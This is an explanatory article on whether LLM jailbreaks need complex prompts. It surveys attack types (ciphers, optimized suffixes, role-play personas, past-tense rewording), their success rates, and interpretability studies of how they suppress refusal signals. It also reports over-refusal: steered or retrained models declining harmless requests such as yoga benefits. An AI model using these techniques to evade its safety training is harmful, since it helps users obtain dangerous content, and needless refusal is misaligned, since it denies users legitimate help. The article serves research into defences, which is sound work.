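# Do successful jailbreaks need complex or obfuscated prompts?

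## What jailbreaks are and how the complexity of a prompt is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help with something its safety training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks look bizarre, such as requests written in cipher, requests buried in a story inside another story, and requests followed by strings of junk characters that a computer search produced. Others can look like ordinary messages, such as a question put in the past tense, translated into Zulu, or asked again and again.

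*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) disputes the intuition that breaking a system should be harder than using it, just as robbing a bank takes more planning than making a withdrawal. If the intuition is right, most successful jailbreaks should use bizarre prompts, and a filter that watches for strange text should stop most attacks. Testing this requires definitions of "successful jailbreak" and "complex", and both are hard to settle.

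### Refusal training and what counts as a jailbreak

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any text, including dangerous material. They then train it to behave as an assistant. Part of this second stage, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals and rewarding the answers that human or automated raters prefer. The second stage also rewards helpfulness, which can conflict with declining harmful requests.

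Safety training makes a chatbot likely, but not certain, to refuse harmful requests. The chatbot normally picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it may refuse a request and then answer the same request a minute later. Many companies therefore add content classifiers, which are separate filters that judge what a prompt or an answer is about and whether it is harmful.

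The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Creo and colleagues define it by its outcome, so any conversation that ends in harmful output counts, whatever the user meant. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) defines it as rewriting a request the model should reject into a different prompt with the same intent that the model answers. The outcome definition is the most useful for judging whether jailbreaks need to be complex, because requiring a rewritten prompt would exclude harmful requests that succeed without being rewritten.

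### What a success rate depends on

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts, as scored by a judge. Changing the set of requests, the judge or the number of attempts can change the rate substantially.

The judge is the person, model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as harmful help. The crudest rule looks for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with a stricter judge on eight attacks against three small open models. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The phrase rule counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, while the stricter judge counted 4 (2.7%), which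 moved the attack from first of the eight to last. The results differed because many answers neither refused nor helped. When the team read one model's answers, 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

The stricter judge was a language model following a published scoring guide, StrongREJECT. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer is rated from 1 to 5 for specificity (*s*) and convincingness (*c*), and its score is (*s* + *c* − 2)/8. Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as successes, so an answer rated 3 on both scales, which scores exactly 0.5, did not count.

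Model judges make mistakes too. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that four common judges agreed with human labels between 69% and 82% of the time on models without extra defences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the judges it audited did little better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. Selection probably explains part of the gap, since the human labellers in the second study saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the refusals that are easy to judge.

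Even a decent judge can invent differences between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two models both fail on half of all requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because its errors lean in different directions, it reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other.

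Rankings of models may depend less on the choice of judge than rankings of attacks do. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a keyword judge and a model judge gave different absolute rates but ranked 79 models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical).

The set of requests matters because some requests labeled harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts from a large earlier study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two fine. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack, and they were surely right to answer many of them.

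Then there is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

At *p* = 1%, ninety attempts bring the chance of at least one success to about 60%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards around half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have a little under a 7% chance of success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the attempts are not independent, but the same safeguard could still have a success rate near 7% when measured per attempt and 50% when measured over ten.

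Repeated attempts also compound the judge's errors. Suppose a model never gives harmful help and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. After fifty attempts per request, the reported success rate would be about 64%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples very many variants of a prompt had the highest success rate of the attacks compared on one model, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

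Chouldechova and colleagues used repeated sampling to question whether sophisticated attacks are as effective as believed. They sent the 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2, a model from 2023, and counted a request as a success if any of fifty answers passed. The success rate was 83%. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods on that model, and less than 60% for most of the rest. The two studies used different judges, the 160 requests include the dubious ones just described, and Llama 2 is old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Still, it is a good reason to compare any clever attack with the bare request, given the same number of tries.

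Studies also differ in whether they calculate success rates per conversation or per request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses conversations, while many others use requests. If ten conversations pursue the same request and only one succeeds, the success rate is 10% per conversation and 100% per request.

### Five things that people call complexity

"Complex" can refer to at least five properties of an attack. A prompt can be an improbable sequence of words or characters. It can be encoded, so that the reader has to undo a cipher or a scheme such as Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) to recover the request. It can be layered, with the request placed inside a fiction within another fiction. It can also be long. These four properties make up the prompt's surface complexity, which anyone who has the prompt can inspect.

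Search effort is the time, queries, computation or skill it took to find a prompt that works. It can't be determined from the prompt's text, because a short, polite sentence may be the first thing a user typed or the thousandth.

In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of finding universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four flagship models and counted a method as universal if its success rate was above 75%. An automated random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Expertise made the search more efficient on Grok 4.5, where 385 of 500 candidates assembled by experts were universal, compared with 63 of 1,000 assembled at random.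 *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that in attacks over several turns of conversation, one method may beat another only because it had a larger search budget.

An attack can be labeled obfuscated or plain based on its surface properties. An obfuscated attack hides the request in an encoding, a layered fiction or machine-optimized text. A plain attack uses ordinary readable language with nothing encoded. Either kind can be easy or hard to find.

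### Putting numbers on a prompt

The usual measure of statistical oddity is perplexity. A language model reads the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/N}.$$

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the inverses multiply to 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8, which means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Four tokens with probabilities of 1/1000 each have a perplexity of 1000, which is in the range of gibberish.

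Two features of the formula cause problems later. First, it takes an average, so ordinary text dilutes strange text: ninety tokens with probability 1/4 followed by ten with probability 1/1000 score only about 7. For this reason, Boreiko and colleagues apply the formula to a sliding window of eight tokens. Second, the score depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Their model counts how often pairs of tokens occur together in a large collection of text, so any pair that is rare in that collection scores as unusual, regardless of who wrote it or why.

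Other measures are simpler. The compression ratio is the size of a text after compression divided by its original size, so repetitive text scores low. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Characters per token is the number of characters in a text divided by the number of tokens the model's tokenizer splits it into.

The number of characters per token falls when text is encoded, because tokenizers have long tokens for strings that are common in ordinary text and split everything else into short fragments. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) show this in *Broken-Token* with a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. In plain English, the passage takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

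These measures can rank the same prompts differently. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, would ideally use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a text. Because no one can compute this in general, they add up the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. Perplexity is based on the average of the same quantity. The paper compares three illustrative conversations with the same harmful result: a long fictional prompt, a short coded one and a plain two-message chat. Their lengths are 2,224, 128 and 504. Their total improbabilities under GPT-2, an early language model, are 354, 108 and 103, so the plain chat scores about the same as the coded prompt despite being four times as long. Dividing improbability by length gives 0.16, 0.84 and 0.20, so the coded prompt scores highest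 by far. A standard compressor gives a similar result, shrinking the fictional prompt by a third and the coded one not at all.

The fiction is the most complex if complexity means length or total information, but the code is the most complex if it means strangeness per character. Creo and colleagues note that no single measure is generally accepted, and in their data most of the measures correlate only weakly with one another.

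### Seven kinds of attack

The table compares seven common types of attack on the five senses of complexity. An optimized suffix is a string, found by computer search, that the attacker appends to the request. A many-shot prompt puts a long run of made-up examples of a compliant assistant before the real question. Persistence means asking again, or pressing on after a refusal. The entries describe a typical example of each type, and individual prompts vary.

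| Attack type | Statistical oddity | Encoding | Layered structure | Length | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | High | Yes | Little | Short to medium | Low once someone knows a code the model can read |
| Nested role-play | Low | No | High | Medium to long | Moderate, mostly writing skill |
| Optimized suffix | Very high | No | None | Short | High, mostly computation |
| Past tense | Low | No | None | Short | Low |
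| Low-resource language | Low to a speaker, high to an English-trained model | No | None | Short | Low, with translation software |
| Many-shot | Low | No | One pattern, repeated | Very long | Moderate: somebody has to write or generate the examples |
| Persistence | Low | No | None in any one message | Short messages, long conversation | Many queries or turns |

No row is high in every column, and the values within a row can differ widely. The optimized suffix, for example, may be only twenty tokens long, but in the set-up that Nguyen and colleagues used, finding one took 250 rounds of 512 candidates, or 128,000 in total.

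Many-shot prompts are hard to classify. Every sentence in one reads normally, and because the pattern repeats, the text compresses well and later examples become easier to predict. Such a prompt would therefore score as simpler than an email on most measures of oddity. Its length is the only sign that it is unusual, and an unreliable one, because people also paste whole contracts and code files into chatbots.

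Low-resource languages are hard to classify for the opposite reason. A Zulu sentence is ordinary to millions of people but scores as improbable under a statistic built on English. Zychlinski and Kainan had a similar problem when ordinary Chinese and Arabic text looked obfuscated by characters per token. They added a second, English-only tokenizer that recognises non-Latin scripts by how it splits them. This doesn't help with Zulu or Hmong, whose speakers write in the Latin alphabet. Whether a prompt in one of these languages counts as "complex" therefore depends partly on the measure used.

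### Three questions in one

"Do successful jailbreaks need complex prompts?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

The claim that jailbreaks need complex prompts is about every jailbreak, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The counterexample must be a plain prompt that works on a model trained to refuse, and a reliable judge must find that the response gives real harmful help. It refutes the claim only for that model and only for the kinds of complexity the prompt lacks. If someone needed ten thousand queries to find the prompt, it shows that the text of a jailbreak need not be complex, but not that a jailbreak can be found without a long search.

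Testing whether complexity helps requires comparing the same requests with and without the disguise, using the same judge and the same number of attempts. It is easy to get the number of attempts wrong. On Vicuna, another 2023 model, Nguyen and colleagues first found that plain rewording beat a nested fiction by 64% to 32%. When they then allowed each method at most five answers per request, the fiction won by 66% to 16%. The limit gave the fiction more tries than before, and gave the rewording fewer tries and fewer starting points.

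A complexity-keyed detector flags prompts for statistical oddity, encoding or length, without regard to their meaning. This approach depends on complexity distinguishing attacks from normal traffic. Harmless prompts matter as much as attacks here, because ordinary users also send code, foreign languages and very long documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and that a filter catches 90% of jailbreaks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts (its false positive rate). Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag nine jailbreaks and about a thousand harmless prompts.

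## Why refusal training fails, in theory and in measurements inside models

The best-known account of why refusal training fails gives no reason to expect that every jailbreak must use strange text. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two "failure modes" of safety training and used them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were among the strongest models that spring. Both models are long obsolete, so the attacks' success rates are out of date, but researchers still start from the two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis, but says the specific reasons why safeguards fail remain insufficiently understood.

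### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues call the first failure competing objectives. An attacker writes a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation. The model answers if the pressure to follow the instruction or produce a likely continuation outweighs its training to refuse.

One of their attacks told the model to begin its reply with a cooperative opening. That request is harmless in itself, and text that opens cooperatively rarely turns into a refusal. The attack worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the team reversed the rules. Without any added instructions, 3% of the requests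 succeeded. The sample is small (22% is seven requests), but the results suggest that the content of the added instruction mattered and that extra text alone was not enough.

Mismatched generalization means that a model can understand some inputs that its refusal training didn't cover. This happens because refusal training uses far less text, and less varied text, than the training before it. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64. Large models learn the encoding from their general training data, but refusal training probably contains few requests written in it.

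If this explanation is right, the attack should fail on a model too weak to read the encoding. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 3% of the Base64 requests and unclear ones to 91%, and it couldn't handle a harmless request in the same format either. GPT-4, the more capable model, gave harmful answers to 34%.

Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would solve neither problem. The objectives compete because of what developers reward, which doesn't change with model size, and larger models gain new abilities that refusal training may not cover. The researchers argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

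### Neither failure requires a disguise

In theory, a jailbreak needs only a gap in the coverage of refusal training, and that gap can be in ordinary language. One readable sentence about how to format the answer can exploit competing objectives, as can an elaborate role-play with a page of rules. Ways to exploit mismatched generalization include ciphers, translations, requests for an article in the style of a particular website and, perhaps, questions in the past tense.

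The 2023 results bear this out. The table gives the share of the 32 requests on which some of the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Text | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | Plain | 3% | 0% |
| Request among many unrelated ones | Plain | 44% | 47% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | Plain | 38% | 0% |
| Restriction to short, simple wording | Plain | 22% | 25% |
| Base64 request and answer | Encoded | 34% | 38% |
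| Popular role-play persona | Readable, with many rules | 75% | 0% |
| Encoding combined with several instructions | Encoded and layered | 94% | 81% |

Some plain attacks worked about as well as the encoding, so attackers didn't need a disguise even then. Adding complexity still helped a great deal, because the combined attack beat all the others. The researchers labeled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, so a stricter judge might have lowered the success rates, perhaps most for the encoded attacks.

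The role-play persona attack never worked on Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and they found that it refused even a harmless request in that format. The training seems to have taught the model to refuse a type of prompt, whatever the prompt asked for. The model was still vulnerable to other types, and for every request, at least one of the attacks worked.

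The theory's weakness is that both of its explanations can fit the same jailbreak. If a past-tense question works, perhaps refusal training never covered the past tense, or perhaps the question sounds like history and so appeals more strongly to helpfulness. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists one at a time, as confirmation of mismatched generalization. But a compound prompt also adds competing instructions, so its success fits both explanations. Wei and colleagues could not see inside GPT-4 or Claude and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Open models allow a more direct test because anyone can inspect their internal numbers.

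### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer updates. Researchers treat this list, the token's internal state, as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the internal states for each group and subtracted:

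$$\mathbf{r} = \text{mean state}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean state}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They did this at every layer, for each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's message, and kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on separate examples. To erase the direction from a state **x**, they rescaled **r** to length 1, written **r̂**, and computed

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

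This removes the part of **x** along **r̂** and keeps the rest, like dropping the north–south part of a journey and keeping the east–west part.

The team tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction made them answer harmful requests they normally refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction requires access to the model itself, so it is a way to alter a model, not a kind of prompt.

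A prompt can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests on a very small model, Qwen 1.8B, alone, with an optimized suffix, and with a suffix of random tokens of the same length. The optimized suffix lowered the refusal signal to about the level seen for harmless requests, while the random tokens left it high. The eight attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the signal normally drew on the words of the request, but with the optimized suffix they drew on the suffix instead.

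That result comes from one suffix on one model, as the researchers acknowledge. If it generalizes, gibberish works because it suppresses a signal that readable text might also suppress. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers some support. The study split the internal states of two models into many separate features, then examined harmful requests paraphrased to look harmless. About 70% of the paraphrases worked. The failed paraphrases left the features linked to refusal almost unchanged, unlike the successful ones.

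Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) searched for one direction that would reveal whether a model was going to refuse. The best candidate scored 0.727, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and steering along a single direction didn't work either. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) got a much cleaner result. It took a refusal direction from a transformer, the standard design for language models, and mapped it into a model that has no attention heads. Removing the mapped direction stopped the second model from refusing, while removing a random one did not.

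The studies used different models and methods, which may explain the disagreement. A single direction is enough to switch refusal off in many open models, but it probably doesn't capture everything that affects whether a model refuses.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Arditi and colleagues warned that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. The distinction matters because a jailbreak that exploits competing objectives could prevent refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. A jailbreak that exploits mismatched generalization might prevent the model from representing the request as harmful at all.

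Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models have distinct internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. They compared internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last formatting token before the reply. At the end of the instruction, the states for harmful requests that a model answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last formatting token, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. The first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

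*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests an alternative explanation, that the model misjudges some requests and both positions reflect harmfulness. The researchers told a model that a user wanted to make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions stood for harmfulness, both should have changed the answer.

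Zhao and colleagues then examined jailbreaks that used suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal signal fell overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of the jailbreaks. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, a detector based on the model's own harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a content classifier that works from the text. Persuasion prompts are plain attacks, so measures of strange text were also unlikely to catch them.

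Papers in this field often describe what a model "believes" or "recognises", but they measure whether its internal states differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. The result depends on the prompts used to find the direction that separates the two. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reported that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested. The attacks that lowered it most, poems and unrelated extra requests, did not have the highest success rates.

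The likely explanation is that different attacks do different things. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B:

- A persona framing left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal.
- Rewriting the request in other words pushed the harmfulness signal below that of harmless prompts, while the refusal signal stayed active.
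- Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both signals, so the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

The persona result fits competing objectives, because the request still registers as harmful and the model answers anyway. The code and rewriting results both fit mismatched generalization. A model can fail to register a request as harmful because it is in code or in unfamiliar but readable words.

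Rewritten requests succeeded even when they activated the refusal direction, so that direction doesn't completely control refusal. The pattern also varies between models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the rewritten requests produced moderate to high levels of both signals.

Chua and colleagues also measured the signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer. With the persona and rewriting attacks, the harmfulness signal came back strongly once the model had begun to write harmful text, but with the code attack it came back only partly. The two signals were distinct during the answer in all five model families tested, but their separation in the prompt was blurred in some, notably Mistral and Qwen.

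The team then trained models so that activity along one direction would come with activity along the other. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the average score on Llama fell from 0.655 to 0.010 for persuasion attacks and from 0.470 to 0.060 for rewriting attacks. The score for the code attack, the obfuscated one, fell only from 0.350 to 0.290, apparently because the attack left so little harmfulness signal to strengthen. It had been the weakest of the three attacks before this training and was by far the strongest afterwards. A defence that works well against plain attacks can therefore still leave obfuscated ones with an advantage. Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to beat their method.

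Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked more closely at role-play in ordinary language, where the harmful request stays in full view. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. For each set of pairs they computed the average difference between the internal states, once for the bare requests (**r**) and once inside the role-play (**δ**), and took

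$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}.$$

A value near 1 means the role-play left the difference between harmful and harmless intact, and a value near 0 means it erased it. Across three model families, successful role-play left the difference strong at the words of the request but weakened it at the point where the answer begins. Refusals returned when the researchers restored the difference, which is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the internal state changes the behaviour.

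They also split each role-play into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that did little alone could matter a lot when combined with the others. Layering can evidently strengthen an attack even when every sentence is readable.

### Thirty-five attacks on five models

Most of these studies compare a few attacks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) compared 35. It applied each attack to 300 harmful requests and included the unmodified requests, making 10,800 prompts. It tested these on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using HarmBench as the automated judge.

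Most of the attacks usually failed, with a median success rate of 2% on Llama 3.2 3B, 4% on Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 10% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 26% on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. The best attack on each model was written in readable language. On Gemma it was a request for an encyclopedia article (35%), on Llama 3.1 and Ministral a role-play persona (40% and over 90%), and on Llama 3.2 and Qwen an instruction about how to begin the reply (14% and over 60%). Base64 and a simple letter-substitution cipher ranked near the bottom on all five models, usually below the unmodified request. Mismatched generalization predicts this for small models, which often can't read a cipher well enough to answer it. These results are only weak evidence of how ciphers fare against larger models.

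In the main experiment, the team tested whether one internal feature explains all these successes. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether a jailbreak would work from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, so it can find only a single direction. The non-linear probes, two kinds of small neural network, can detect more complicated patterns. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, and the team held back a fifth of it for testing.

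When the test data came from the same 35 attacks, the probes were right 70% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Linear probes did about as well as non-linear ones. The model's internal state before the first word of its answer therefore contains a good deal of information about whether a familiar kind of attack will succeed.

The team then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the probe, and many probes did worse than guessing on the attack they hadn't seen. Ministral was the exception, at 74% to 79%. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks work through different internal features, and that there is no simple universal "jailbreak feature" for defenders to look for.

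The result supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to. The probes were trained on balanced data but tested on all 300 attempts from each left-out attack, and on most models these attempts mainly failed. On Llama 3.2, where the best attack succeeded 14% of the time, always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate. A probe that ranks the prompts sensibly can still score badly on such data if it predicts success too often. This could also help explain why Ministral, where attacks often succeed, looks like the exception. The researchers note that universal features may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

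To test whether the features found by the probes affect compliance or only correlate with it, the team used the probes to alter the models' internal states while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. Unaltered, the models complied with 21% of the requests on average. Pushing the states towards what a linear probe associated with success raised compliance to 28%, and pushing them away lowered it to 15%. With the simpler of the two non-linear probes, compliance rose to 41% and fell to 5%. The features evidently influence behaviour, and a single direction captures only part of them.

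These results don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would behave, since outsiders can't inspect the internal states of closed models, and those models are far more capable than the ones in the study. The results also don't show which attacks people use, because the researchers deliberately included the 35 methods in equal numbers.

More recent evidence suggests that some signals do carry over between attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when trained on three families of harmful prompts. This can be consistent with Kirch and colleagues' findings. Their probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, whereas a defence only needs to respond to a harmful request, and harmfulness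 may look similar inside the model even when attacks succeed for different reasons.

Attackers can remove that signal too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack, all of which scored well below its threshold. The probe also blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark, although its threshold was set to block only 1% of a general collection of instructions. Developers are nevertheless preparing such probes for use in products, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes.

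## Experiments with requests reworded in plain language

Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of GPT-4o or Claude, but they can change one thing about a harmful request and test whether the model still refuses it. If the model complies and the changed request is still short, readable and unencoded, the result is a counterexample to the claim that jailbreaks need complex prompts. Researchers have tested changes in grammatical tense, translation and everyday persuasion.

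### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned harmful requests into questions about what people used to do. The same change would turn the harmless request "How do I make sourdough bread?" into "How did people make sourdough bread?"

The past-tense experiment started with 100 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap and already dated model, wrote up to 20 past-tense versions of each request. A request counted as a success if at least one version got a harmful answer. Three automated judges scored the answers: GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule that checks for stock refusal phrases.

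On GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, the GPT-4 judge rated 1% of the direct requests successful. With up to 20 past-tense rewordings per request, the rate rose to 88%, or to 65% and 73% according to the other two judges. Some of the rise came from the extra tries, so it is fairer to compare the 1% with the 57% of requests that succeeded after a single rewording.

The table gives the results for all ten models. The GPT-4 judge scored every column except the last.

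| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama-3 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
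| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

Llama-3 8B did best, but it ran with a special instruction that encouraged refusals. The results also depend heavily on the judge, and switching judges halves the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The future-tense column is there because a past-tense rewording changes more than the tense. Many of the original requests told the model to write something, such as a tutorial or a social media post, and the rewording turned them into questions. A future-tense version is also a question, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the tense. On GPT-4o, future-tense questions succeeded 61% of the time, which suggests that much of the effect came from asking a general question in place of giving an order. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they succeeded only 5% of the time, so there the past tense did nearly all the work. (The paper's appendix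 prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, presumably by mistake, so readers can't check exactly how the two differed.)

The attack was weaker on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense. It also worked less well on very specific tasks, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. It did best when general knowledge was enough to answer the question. That is a reason to be a little cautious about the success rates, because a general account of how people once did something may be less useful to an attacker than what was originally requested.

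### Past tense against optimized suffixes

For comparison, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested an obfuscated attack on OpenAI's models, using optimized suffixes that other researchers had found on Vicuna. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the suffixes and the past-tense rewording each succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded on 1%, no better than asking directly, while the past-tense rewording succeeded on 65%.

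This comparison shows a plain attack working on a model where a much stranger-looking one had stopped working. It doesn't compare the best version of each attack, because nobody had optimized those suffixes against GPT-4o and OpenAI had had time to defend against a well-known method.

Similarly, R2D2's developers had trained it specifically to resist optimized suffixes, but past-tense requests succeeded more often on it than on any of the other nine models, according to the GPT-4 judge. R2D2 also answered 23% of the direct requests, the highest share of any model, so the suffix training can't fully explain the result. Still, that training evidently didn't teach it to resist harmful requests reworded as questions about the past.

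### Training a model to refuse past-tense requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried the obvious fix, adding past-tense examples to refusal training, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They then tested the trained model on the other 50 requests.

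When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of 100 borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. With refusals at 30% of the mix, it refused 61% of these harmless requests. With refusals at 2%, the lowest share tested, it refused 6% of them, but 24% of the attacks still succeeded.

The retrained model may refuse harmless requests more or less often than these results suggest. Adding ordinary training data would probably improve the trade-off, as the researchers say. But the borderline requests matched the harmful ones in topic and not in tense, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would refuse a student's innocent question about history.

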